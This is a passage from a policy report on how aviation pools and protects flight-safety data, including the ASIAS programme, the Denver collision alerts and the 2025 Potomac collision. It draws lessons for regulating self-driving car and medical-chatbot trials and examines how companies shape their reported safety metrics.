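*Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) points out that flight data reliably show what happened but not why. An unstable approach looks much the same in the data whether the crew were tired, distracted or following a late instruction from air traffic control. To find out why, some airlines use line operations safety audits (LOSA), in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights.

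Observers record threats, which are difficulties the crew did not cause, such as bad weather or a confusing instruction. They also record the crew's errors and how the crew dealt with both. The airline promises not to punish anyone for what an observer sees. Continental Airlines held the first audit of this kind in 1996 and used the findings to set targets for improvement, according to Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*.

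Threats are common on ordinary flights. Observers on 132 IranAir flights found at least one threat on 73% of them, with an average of 2.19 per flight and a maximum of seven, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit. Half of the threats came up before take-off. The sample roughly matched the airline's schedule, with Fokker 100s making up half of both departures and observations. This makes the results easier to generalise than an agreement rate from cases a company picked itself.

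Observers at Regional Express, an Australian airline, recorded an average of 4.9 threats per flight in 57 observations of 30 crews (AeroSafety World, 2007). That is more than twice IranAir's figure, but the two airlines fly different routes and their observers may have counted differently, so the gap doesn't show that Regional Express is more dangerous.

The combined archive of audits revealed a pattern that a recorder would probably have missed. Crews that broke no rules on purpose made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors per flight. The average was 3.9 in a comparison group of flights with deliberate rule-breaking, although crews everywhere faced about the same number of threats, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. This doesn't establish that shortcuts cause mistakes, since a tired or careless crew might do both, but an airline can still treat shortcuts as a warning sign.

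Crews probably fly more carefully with an observer behind them, so audits are likely to undercount errors. Audit samples are also small. By the rule of three, an audit of 132 flights could miss a problem that occurs on one flight in 50. Flight data cover far more flights in less depth, so the two methods work best together.

The audits also contributed to a broader idea, which the Flight Safety Foundation calls learning from all operations. If crews meet a threat on most flights and almost never crash, they must be handling most threats well, and an airline could study how. The foundation began a series of papers on the idea with *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022), and its *New Architecture for Learning* argues that airlines should collect data on what goes right as well as on hazards. The proposal is reasonable, but there is little evidence yet of results. A good recovery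 is also harder to define than a bad approach, so software would struggle to count good recoveries.

### Pooling data from many airlines

An airline that lands at a given airport only a few times a day may have too little data to notice a problem there. In 2007 the FAA and the industry set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) to combine data from many airlines. According to ASIAS's own history, it began with seven airlines and has grown to more than 220 members, including operators of small aircraft and helicopters.

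Airlines send flight data and written reports from staff to ASIAS. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and combines them with public sources such as radar tracks and weather records. Each airline still owns its data, and other members cannot see them directly. ASIAS sends benchmarks back through an online portal, so each airline can compare its own rate of, for example, unstable approaches with the average for the other members. Analysts pass hazards that affect many airlines to joint teams of government and industry, which decide how to respond.

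Airlines file written reports under inconsistent categories, and important details such as the location are often buried in the text. The researchers who read the federal crash reports on self-driving cars also had this problem. By January 2013 ASIAS had access to more than 136,000 reports, far too many for a few people to read closely, so MITRE used software to sort them into common categories and extract the locations.

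An early study looked at false or overly cautious ground-proximity warnings that crews were getting in Northern California. The analysts used the findings to identify other places with many such warnings, and the industry and the FAA adopted three safety measures in response. In 2014 they adopted the first measures that were based on ASIAS data and not prompted by an accident or incident. These dealt with aircraft that strayed from their planned routes after take-off.

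### Collision alerts at Denver

The best-documented example is at Denver's airport. In 2004 the airport finished work on runway 16R, which is parallel to runway 16L. Pilots approaching the two runways began to get many alerts from their collision-avoidance system, which tells them to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

Many of these alerts were unnecessary. According to the FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Alerts at Denver* (2022), engineers had not designed the alerting software for the way controllers space aircraft on Denver's parallel approaches. Unnecessary alerts can be dangerous if pilots learn to ignore them. The FAA found that on about 17% of approaches, crews had switched the system to a mode that gives no climb or descend instructions, while the aircraft were still converging. Crews in about 20% of aircraft switched to that mode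 after getting an instruction.

In 2010 a joint government and industry team recommended changes to reduce the alerts. In 2019 controllers began keeping the two streams of aircraft 1,000 feet apart in height. The alerts became less common before the final approach but more common during it, so the overall rate stayed about the same. Anyone who looked only at the earlier part of the approach would have concluded that the change had worked.

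ASIAS then supplied analysis to a team studying collision risk, and the team chose a new approach to runway 16R, angled 3 degrees away from the old one. Seven nautical miles from the runway, this moves an aircraft roughly 2,000 feet to the side. The FAA's *Planned Implementation of 3° Lateral Offset Approaches Serving Runway 16R at Denver* gave pilots a start date of 30 November 2023.

Aireon's *Tracking Mitigation Efficacy* counted 466 alerts in the 60 days before the change and 18 in the 60 days after it, a fall of 96%. Aireon sells flight-tracking data, so it has a reason to publicise the result. The paper didn't divide the counts by the number of landings, and it compared autumn with winter. But landings at a major airport don't fall by anything like 96% between November and January, and the count has stayed at about 20 every 60 days since. A more serious doubt is that the count would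 also have fallen if more pilots had switched off the instructions. The FAA's notice asked pilots to leave them on, which makes this less likely, but it can't be ruled out from the counts alone.

The Denver case easily meets this report's standard for regulatory learning, since the data led the FAA to redesign an approach. But the change that worked came 13 years after the recommendation. The data could show everyone that the problem existed, but couldn't settle who should pay to fix it. Aviation experts told The Colorado Sun (2022) that industry leaders had objected to other routes because they would take airlines more time and fuel.

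### The legal bargain

American airlines choose whether to monitor flight data and whether to join ASIAS. In return for taking part, they get two kinds of protection.

Airlines that share flight data have two protections, one against punishment and one against public disclosure. Under FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the FAA will not use data from an approved programme to take action against an airline or its staff, except over criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must give the FAA its aggregate data. A 1996 law also lets the FAA withhold safety information that people provide voluntarily, if it finds that releasing it would discourage them from providing more and that withholding it fits the agency's safety duties. FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) applies this law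 to flight data.

In October 2026, an FAA order extended the secrecy to the reports, risk assessments and meeting records that companies share with the US Aviation Safety Team, the partnership that now includes ASIAS. The order does not protect information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA can also publish anonymous or combined figures to explain a change in its rules.

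International rules are stricter about taking part. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, requires airlines to run a flight data programme for aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 27 tonnes, which includes most passenger jets. The programme must also be non-punitive, which shows that a regulator can make monitoring compulsory and still protect the people being monitored.

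Protection probably matters most for information that only a person can provide. A flight recorder logs a fast approach whether or not the pilot wants it to, but it can't log that the pilot misheard an instruction and corrected the mistake in time. US airline staff can report such errors through the Aviation Safety Action Program, a voluntary scheme that protects them from most penalties. Without that protection, pilots would be risking their careers when they reported mistakes to help others.

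Some evidence supports this argument, though nobody has tested it directly. Membership of ASIAS grew enormously under these protections, and when the FAA asked for comments on flight data monitoring in 2026, the only reply was a supportive one from the main pilots' union. But the FAA had also pressed airlines to join after a fatal crash near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, so the protections don't explain all of the growth. Protection doesn't guarantee candour either, since ABC's pilots reported none of their nine low approaches.

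Protecting staff from punishment when they report problems can also go too far. In 2009 the US transport department's inspector general, its internal auditor, called the staff reporting scheme a "missed opportunity" that was open to abuse. The auditor wanted the FAA to make clear that the scheme was not an amnesty, and to have inspectors look into hazards that staff reported repeatedly (Trautvetter, 2009).

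The bargain also has drawbacks for the public, because passengers can't use the data to compare airlines and outside researchers can't check whether the pooled data support the FAA's conclusions. Most of the success stories about ASIAS come from ASIAS itself. In Denver, outsiders could check the result, because aircraft broadcast their positions and Aireon could count the alerts separately.

### Who could use the pooled data

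The DOT Office of Inspector General's later report, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), praised the growth of ASIAS but found that the FAA did not let its inspectors use the confidential data to oversee airlines. Only about 70 accounts at the agency gave access to the data. The Washington Times (2013) described it as a trove of data that the agency's inspectors couldn't see.

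The auditors surveyed inspectors and analysts. Of the 292 who knew something about ASIAS, 216 (74%) thought that seeing national trends would improve oversight. For example, an inspector whose airline was about to start flying a new type of aircraft could learn what had gone wrong with it elsewhere. These are only opinions, and nearly half of those surveyed did not reply, but they came from the officials best placed to use the data.

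The FAA answered that airlines had never provided the data for surveillance. That is a fair reason to keep names out, and it explains why airlines felt able to join, but it is a poor reason to withhold anonymous national trends, which could not expose any one airline. The FAA had promised to share these trends by 2010, then moved the date to the end of 2015. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still had no access to them.

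The auditors also found that five of the 76 safety measures the joint team for commercial aviation had adopted since 2007 came from the confidential data. That is a small share for a system that took in data from millions of flights, though this is partly because the programme was new.

The data also had gaps. Member airlines made 95% of US commercial airline flights, but ASIAS had flight data for only about 41%. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its data each month because it lacked the maintenance staff to download the rest. Some types of aircraft that made more than 100,000 flights a year had no flight data.

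These gaps can matter. Colgan Air, the airline in the 2009 crash, had no working flight data programme. Federal accident investigators thought Colgan might have benefited from other airlines' information about the same type of aircraft, including stall warnings, which alert pilots that the wings are about to lose lift.

### Did it make flying safer?

The fatal accident rate of US commercial aviation has fallen sharply since the 1990s, but ASIAS can't have caused most of the improvement. In 2007, the year ASIAS began, the joint safety team reported that the rate had already fallen by 83%. Some airlines were monitoring flight data by then, and GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997) said their early experience showed the potential of these programmes. But airlines also had better ground-proximity warnings, more reliable aircraft and better training, and no study compared otherwise similar airlines with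 and without monitoring. The joint team later aimed to halve the rate again by 2025. That year, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, which a later section covers.

The Flight Safety Foundation reports that in a flight data programme for business jets, the share of flights with unstable approaches fell from 12.8% in 2006 to 4.5% in 2009. *Safety in Numbers* (Darby, 2010) gives the drop in the last of those years as 36%. This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because the group of companies grew during the period and the newcomers may have been safer to start with.

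Less encouragingly, the rate rose from 3.2% in 2009 to 3.8% in 2010. The 2009 figure is lower than the 4.5% published before, which suggests that the analysts had changed how they counted. The Flight Safety Foundation broke the rate down by how long each company had taken part.

| Year in the programme | Approaches that were unstable |
|---|---|
| First | 4.7% |
| Second | 3.0% |
| Third | 3.4% |
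| Fourth | 3.6% |
| Fifth | 2.6% |

The drop after the first year fits with companies learning from their data. It also fits a simpler explanation, that pilots take more care once they know software checks every landing. Either would make flying safer, but only learning would help other companies. Companies that stay for five years may also be the most careful.

The evidence is therefore better for particular fixes than for the programmes as a whole. At Denver and Charlotte, the data pointed to a procedure that could be changed. At Denver, comparing the number of alerts before and after the change was a fairly clear test of whether it had worked.

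### What AI trials could copy

Self-driving cars already record their own movements in more detail than most airliners do, and a report on hard braking resembles an airline's list of flights that crossed a limit. If California also collected a simple measure of all braking, the DMV could see a gradual shift toward harder braking before many cars crossed the threshold.

Recording the data is easier than agreeing on what good performance looks like. Airlines agree on how an aircraft should approach a runway, down to the speed and angle. No such standard exists for a conversation between a patient and Doctronic's chatbot. But doctors agree on some rules, such as checking the kidneys of patients who take metformin, a diabetes drug. Software could flag every renewal that broke such a rule, but only if the company could see the test results, which it often can't.

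Pooling also works better when companies use the same equipment. Many airlines fly the same model of aircraft, so when one finds a fault, the others benefit from knowing about it. Waymo and Zoox each write their own driving software, so a flaw in one system may not exist in the other. But both companies' cars drive on the same streets. The hazards at Denver and Charlotte came more from the place and its procedures than from any one airline, and robotaxi companies could share similar findings about a confusing junction or a traffic light failure.

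Companies would have to want to share their routine reports. Airlines gain little by hiding hazards from one another, since a crash on one airline frightens passengers away from others, and few airlines advertise themselves as safer than their rivals. Robotaxi companies compete on safety and regard their data on failures as commercially valuable. An independent organization like MITRE could reduce some of their reluctance to share by combining several companies' data before anyone else saw it.

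The protection is the hardest feature to copy because AI trials have a different purpose. The FAA licenses and inspects airlines by other means, so it can leave the pooled data out of decisions about any one airline. California's DMV and Utah's office need routine reports partly to decide whether a company may continue. If they promised never to act on the data, companies might report more candidly, but the reports would be much less useful.

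A regulator could keep using mileage, stoppages and agreement rates in permit decisions, while letting staff report near misses and doubts about the system to a separate, protected scheme. Companies would have an incentive to move embarrassing facts into the protected scheme, so the regulator would need to list in advance what belongs outside it. It should also copy the FAA's exceptions, so that a company accused of misleading officials, as Cruise was, could not claim protection.

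Cockpit audits would be easier to copy in AI trials, because they don't need standard equipment or cooperation between rivals. Trained observers could ride in a random sample of robotaxis, or follow a random sample of Doctronic's renewals from the first question to the pharmacy and then call the patient. The call could reveal facts missing from the excerpts Doctronic already sends to Utah. Even a sample as small as IranAir's first audit would be enough to show which difficulties come up every day.

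## How do companies shape the numbers they report?

Airlines have little to gain by making the flight data they pool look better, because the FAA has promised not to use the data against them and competitors cannot see it. California, by contrast, published its disengagement reports on self-driving cars, and the press ranked companies by them each year, which gave companies a reason to want good numbers. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) called Waymo and Cruise "the leaders in the clubhouse" for miles driven between disengagements.

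Gaming means improving a reported number without improving the thing it measures. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, argued in the same decade that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, the more they will corrupt it and distort the activity it describes.

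A company can shape the numbers it reports in four ways without lying. It can choose what counts as an event, move activity outside the report's scope, change its behaviour to suit the measure, or choose the timing.

### Choosing what counts

California's old rule required companies to report takeovers that followed a failure of the technology or were needed for safety. Each company had to decide which takeovers met this definition, and most takeovers did not qualify. Waymo (2016) told the DMV that its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, and it reported 124 disengagements. Even if "many thousands" meant only 3,000, it reported about one in 24. Waymo also reminded the DMV that the department had written the definition to exclude routine takeovers, which makes the DMV's later complaint about them harder to understand.

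Waymo's drivers took control whenever they had doubts, and sometimes only to make the ride smoother. Engineers then replayed the takeovers in a simulator, predicted what the car and other road users would have done, and tried thousands of variations in speed and timing to learn which takeovers mattered for safety. According to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), a replay can distinguish a nervous driver's false alarm from a mistake that would have ended in a crash.

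Simulation is a sensible way to find out whether safety required a takeover, but the company builds the simulator and decides how near a miss must be to count. Suppose that, without the takeover, a car would have passed a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare. One company might report the case, while another might leave it out because nobody would have been hit, and the DMV would never learn of it.

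Waymo also set the thresholds at which its software detected a fault and handed control back to the driver. Its headline disengagement rate fell by 75% in a year, from 0.80 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles. About 95% of that fall came from these handovers, which dropped from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles. Takeovers that drivers began fell only from 0.16 to 0.13, a change small enough to be chance. Waymo may well have fixed the faults, and it described its thresholds as conservative, but looser thresholds would have produced the same fall.

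Apple's change of method in 2018 had a much larger effect. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* reports the company's explanation that until June 2018 it counted every time a driver took over, including for roadworks or an approaching ambulance, and every time the software gave up control. From July it reported only "important disengagements", which might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation.

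| Company | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, early 2017 | One in less than a mile | One every 200 miles |
| Waymo, 2016 | "Many thousands" in the year | 124, or one every 5,128 miles |
| Apple, 2017 to 2018 | 76,557 in 24,604 miles, or about 3 per mile | 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles |

Apple's two counts cover different periods, so the car may have improved, but improvement can't plausibly explain a rate more than 6,000 times lower. The Uber figures, which Fortune (2017) reported, cover the same weeks. The narrow figure includes only takeovers that prevented a serious accident.

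Apple's first count included far more than the law required, so narrowing it was defensible. The second count may have been too narrow, because the rule covered any failure of the technology, even a harmless one. Apple's published figure for 2018 combined the two counts. *Waymo Had Fewest Autonomous Vehicle Disengagements in Calif* (Matthews, 2019) reports it as 872 disengagements per 1,000 miles, against 0.09 for Waymo. Only Uber did worse, with one every 0.4 miles (The Robot Report). The next year Apple reported one every 118 miles (Claims Journal), which was about 100 times better than its 2018 average but 17 times worse than its results for late 2018. Apple may have changed its counting again or moved to harder roads.

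The causes that companies listed gave officials little help in deciding which events belonged in the count. Matthews notes that Waymo gave reasons such as an unwanted manoeuvre or a reckless road user, whereas Apple wrote "manual takeover" or "controls". An official could not tell from the word "controls" whether to count an event.

### Driving outside the report

A company can also report accurately but do much of its driving under conditions that don't require reports. Most of Waymo's miles stayed out of California's disengagement reports because deployed vehicles were exempt. Other companies had more choice. Claims Journal reports that Arizona and Florida became centres for testing partly because they required no disclosure. Uber abandoned a trial in San Francisco rather than apply for a California testing permit, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*.

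In Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, said that to look better he would drive a lot of easy motorway miles in California and do his real testing anywhere else. He was describing an incentive and did not accuse a particular company of acting on it.

Tesla shows how much classification can affect what a company reports. It has held a California testing permit for years but has reported almost no test driving. For 2016 it reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles. According to IEEE Spectrum, all but a handful happened in four cars over one long weekend, possibly while Tesla was filming a promotional video. For 2019 it reported a single 12-mile drive around its headquarters, with no disengagements. These add up to 562 miles, the same total since 2016 that Reuters gives in *Musk touts California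 robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). Tesla reported no miles for the six years to 2025.

In those years many Tesla owners were using a feature called Full Self-Driving. Tesla treats it as driver assistance because a human has to supervise it. Such systems are Level 2 on the scale engineers use to grade automation, and California's reporting duty began at Level 3, as Crowe explains. Tesla told the DMV in its 2018 filing that it had operated no autonomous vehicles "as defined by California law", according to The Robot Report. Since July 2025 Tesla has also run what it called a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area, but human drivers operate the cars with Full Self-Driving switched on, so none of the miles count.

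The classification is legally sound as long as a human is actually driving, and the state regulator that authorised the Bay Area service agrees that the service is not autonomous. The classification also has a drawback for Tesla, because assisted miles do not count towards the 50,000 it needs before it can apply to test without a driver.

Companies can still use a different label for the public. In December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles, nearly all of them presumably outside California. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. If it did, Tesla was advertising supervised driving as autonomous while reporting zero autonomous miles for it to the DMV.

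### Drivers who wait too long

If a low takeover rate makes a company look good, its test drivers may learn to wait longer before taking over, which improves the rate but endangers people in front of the car. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving team before becoming chief executive of Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging companies by the rate creates an "odd incentive" and puts pressure on drivers as they decide whether to take over.

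There is little evidence that this happened. Urmson described the risk but gave no example. The closest testimony is about mileage, the other number used to calculate the rate. A former Uber test driver told Business Insider that his team was under intense pressure to log miles in December 2017. He said drivers skipped bathroom breaks because stopping could disrupt the system, and restarting it could take up to an hour. This is one man's account, and it does not show that anyone delayed a takeover. Waymo told the DMV that it was not trying to minimise disengagements and that its drivers erred on the side of caution.

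The reports could hardly have shown whether drivers were taking over later, because a takeover that comes a second late looks the same on the form as a prompt one. A regulator would have to check the sensor records to see whether drivers were letting cars get closer to obstacles each year before taking over.

Discarding needless takeovers afterwards gives drivers some protection, because they need not hesitate for fear that a false alarm will be reported. A rule that counted every takeover would be harder to manipulate but would penalise caution. A regulator that wants both an honest count and careful drivers should therefore ask companies to report all takeovers in confidence, and should not judge them directly on those reports.

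Companies can also change where and how the car drives. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* quotes Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt, who wrote that companies chose their demonstration routes carefully, avoided cyclists and pedestrians, and limited the manoeuvres their cars attempted, all to keep disengagements down. Vogt had an interest in saying so, since Cruise tested on San Francisco's difficult streets and looked worse in comparison. In prescribing, a company could raise its agreement rate by recommending renewal only in the easiest cases, though Doctronic has considered the opposite tuning in Utah.

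### Choosing the moment

For 2020 Cruise reported 27 disengagements in about 770,000 miles, or one every 28,520 miles. In a blog post that Crowe quotes, the company emphasized the second half of the year, when it drove more than 60,000 miles between disengagements, and the last three months, when it had none. It called this a tenfold improvement on the same months of 2019.

If Cruise drove a quarter of its miles in those last three months, it went about 190,000 miles without a disengagement. By the rule of three, that is compatible with one disengagement every 64,000 miles, roughly the rate for the second half as a whole. Every figure was accurate, but choosing a period without disengagements made progress look faster than the evidence supported.

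That was publicity, and the DMV still received data for the full year. A fixed reporting period takes away much of a company's freedom to choose dates, but the company can still decide when to run its hardest tests or, as Tesla did in 2016, do nearly all its reported testing in a few days.

### Where researchers have measured gaming

The self-driving record mostly shows opportunities for companies to game their numbers. In other fields, researchers could measure gaming because they had a second source to compare with the reported numbers.

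Air pollution provides the clearest test. Many American monitors for airborne particles ran only one day in six, on a public schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Eric Zou (2021) used satellite measurements to compare the air around those monitors on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the gap was concentrated in periods when an area risked breaching federal limits. Weather is unlikely to explain the gap because it doesn't follow a six-day cycle. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to lower pollution on those days. The effect is small on average, but it matters for an area close to the limit.

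The stakes were higher in English health care, where managers who missed waiting-time targets could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) draws on audits, inspections and evidence to Parliament. Inspectors had found that about a third of ambulance services "corrected" response times to fit within the eight-minute target. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the four-hour limit for emergency departments. One eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and at least 25 patients lost vision over two years.

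Bevan and Hood's evidence is a collection of cases, so it doesn't show how large the effect was overall. Reported waits also fell sharply, and some of the fall was surely real, but Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much because nobody had systematically audited the figures.

For clinical trials, the protocol is a second source against which published results can be checked. An-Wen Chan and colleagues (2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995 with the articles that followed. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the result a trial is chiefly designed to test. The odds that an article fully reported a measure of benefit were 2.4 times as high when the result was statistically significant as when it was not.

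Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared the outcomes reported in new trial articles in five leading medical journals with those planned in advance. Only 9 of 67 trials reported their outcomes properly. The rest left out a total of 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 faulty trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Outsiders could prove the switching because the trials had been registered in advance, although registration had not prevented it.

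### When different numbers are honest

Some differences between companies' numbers may have causes other than gaming. A DMV spokesman told Claims Journal that permit holders had different goals and business models and tested in different places and conditions. Pete Kelly, an automotive analyst, thought policymakers should spell out when a driver ought to take over. Apple told the regulator that it had changed its method, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the change.

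Waymo (2019) wrote that a lower disengagement rate showed its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. A year later, it said the rate gave no relevant insight into its system. A bad result doesn't explain the change, because Waymo's figure had improved in the meantime from about 11,000 miles per disengagement to 13,219. But Cruise had almost caught up, at 12,221, which may have made the ranking less attractive to Waymo.

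Companies also need a reason to game their numbers, and the DMV gave them little. None of its known actions against companies followed a rising disengagement rate. In 2021 it suspended Kaizr, another company testing in California, for failing to file a disengagement report, as Crowe notes. The pressure came from the press and investors, who had no better figures. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving vehicles, found some of the companies' objections valid and others disingenuous, because the companies did not adequately explain the circumstances of each disengagement.

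A company's motive for changing a definition matters less to a regulator than to a court, because an honest change misleads as badly as a dishonest one and much the same remedies work for both. A fixed threshold means staff don't have to judge each case, and an automatic log stops them from applying the threshold generously. The ambulance services had a fixed threshold of eight minutes, but it failed because people could edit the times.

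Spot checks can catch the remaining omissions if they are large enough. Suppose Waymo had discarded 3,000 takeovers in 2016, and the DMV had reviewed a random 100 of them and found nothing reportable. By the rule of three, which gives a 95% confidence limit, up to 90 of the discarded takeovers could still have been reportable, compared with the 124 that Waymo reported.

### What companies could still game in California

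The California DMV's 2026 rules make the reported numbers matter more. A company that wants to expand its driverless testing, for instance to new areas, must now submit a year of data on system failures, hard braking and crashes with its application, according to the DMV. The company chooses when to apply, so it can wait until a bad month drops out of the year, though waiting delays its expansion.

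The report on system failures is the easiest to shape. Companies proposed this measure to replace disengagements. They still decide whether a driver took over in response to a malfunction, so they can still make the kind of choice Apple made in 2018. The DMV's power to demand sensor records is a useful check, but officials can hardly ask for records of an event that nobody reported. They would need a list of all takeovers to sample from, and the rules do not require one.

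Reports of immobilised cars leave out a stuck car that eventually frees itself, which could encourage a company that cares about the count to delay sending help while its car blocks the lane. The DMV could detect such delays in passenger service if it obtained the CPUC's list of stops of two minutes or more and compared it with the company's reports.

Hard-braking figures are harder to manipulate because they come from sensors. A company could program its cars to brake just below the threshold of 5 metres per second squared, but a car travelling at 40 miles per hour would then need about 32 metres to stop, compared with 23 metres at 7 metres per second squared. Few companies would accept the extra crashes, which they would also have to report. A safer way to lower the figures would be to test on streets with speed limits below 35 miles per hour, where hard braking isn't counted.

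Mileage is the simplest figure to verify, but companies can still exploit it through their choice of road. The new rules for heavy lorries also let a manufacturer meet part of the mileage requirement outside California, if the conditions are the same or comparable. The DMV will judge what is comparable, but the manufacturer picks which miles to submit. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test self-driving lorries in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

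The reports still exclude driver assistance, but a company may no longer be able to keep a system out of them just by calling it that. Under the new definition, the DMV can consider demonstrations of the technology, reports from other regulators and media coverage when it decides whether a vehicle counts as autonomous. If a company advertises that its car drives itself, the DMV could use the advertisement as evidence.

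## Why do many reports go unread?

A report can fail to influence a regulator's decision in four ways. Nobody may open it. Someone may open it but be unable to analyse it, because it is a scan, a page of free text or a file that doesn't match the others. Someone may analyse it, but it may be nobody's job to act on the result. Or the law may keep it from the people who would act.

The four failures need different remedies. Better file formats can help with the FDA's many PDF drug reports, but they would not have given San Francisco the robotaxi stoppage records that Waymo claimed as confidential. A 2025 collision near Washington involved all four failures.

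### The close calls near Washington

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted helicopter path along the river's east bank that crossed the approach to runway 33.

A year later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). According to the report, analysts at ASIAS, the programme that pools airlines' safety data, reviewed 944,179 commercial flights into and out of the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In 15,214 cases, or about one for every 62 flights, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet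 vertically. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

Many of the encounters in the larger figure were probably routine, because a nautical mile is more than 6,000 feet and controllers often let a pilot who can see another aircraft keep clear of it by eye. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are much harder to dismiss as routine.

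Other records also contained warnings, though some may describe the same events.

| Record | Close calls with helicopters | Period | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | 85 | February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 | January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA's air traffic arm and ASIAS |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | 90 | March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA's air traffic arm and ASIAS |
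| Reports to NASA's voluntary scheme | 33 | 1988 to 2024 | Public |
| Instructions to climb or descend from airliners' collision-avoidance systems | 78 | 2021 to 2024 | Each airline and ASIAS |

The radar records were the fullest source, but before the accident nobody at the FAA routinely counted the close encounters in them. Staff used one of the two radar-based systems mainly to study how efficiently traffic moved. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for finding patterns in such data, but withdrew it for revision after three months. When the NTSB finished its report, the FAA had no date for using the process nationwide.

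The standard measure of collision risk was also misleading, because it made the airport look safer than average. Near the airport, collision-avoidance systems told pilots to climb or descend on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257. But to prevent false alarms, the systems withhold these instructions from aircraft descending below 900 feet, and airliners landing on runway 33 crossed the helicopter route well below that height. The systems still give a milder warning there, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record it.

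The FAA also had not defined how close was too close for two aircraft. The first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation by the NTSB official who led the work on safety data.

FAA staff did review some of the data. The agency's software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 and sent them to staff, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. They classified none of the encounters as a near collision.

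Controllers at the airport's tower recognized the danger but could not remove it. After a near collision in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or abolishing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they did not adopt the proposal. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its chart rules allowed such markings only for hazards on the ground. Some staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems.

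Secrecy and poor sharing kept the data from others who could have acted on it. PSA could see its own flight data and ASIAS summaries that arrived three to six months late, but not the FAA's radar counts. The Army did not belong to ASIAS and did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Its battalion near Washington had no hazard reports on file about the routes. Helicopter crews often never learned that they had set off an alert in an airliner's cockpit. One helicopter operator that did find out changed its procedures, which is good evidence, though from a single case, that the information would have been useful to crews.

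NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in March 2025 that the FAA could have used the data "any time", FlightGlobal reported. The probable causes the NTSB later listed included the FAA's failure to review routes and available data, its failure to act on recommendations, the position of the route, and too much reliance on pilots seeing each other.

Hindsight makes the counts look clearer than they were, since other busy airports may have similar counts and no collision. But nobody needed statistics to see the problem with the route. The NTSB calculated from charts and aerial photographs that a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to runway 33. FAA rules required a yearly review of helicopter charts, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had done one for the Washington area. Better data analysis would have helped,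 but so would that review.

The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the accident and removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. It has since used position data to look for similar conflicts across the country. The NTSB also wants it to define a close encounter, publish a database of them and promptly tell everyone involved in one. The FAA's changes are regulatory learning, but it already had most of the necessary data before the accident, which killed 67 people.

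### The drone test sites

The Washington data came from everyday flying, but the FAA's drone test sites were explicitly meant to produce evidence. Congress told the agency to set them up so that companies could try difficult operations, such as flying beyond the operator's line of sight, and the FAA's 2018 plan listed gathering data for its decisions as a key goal.

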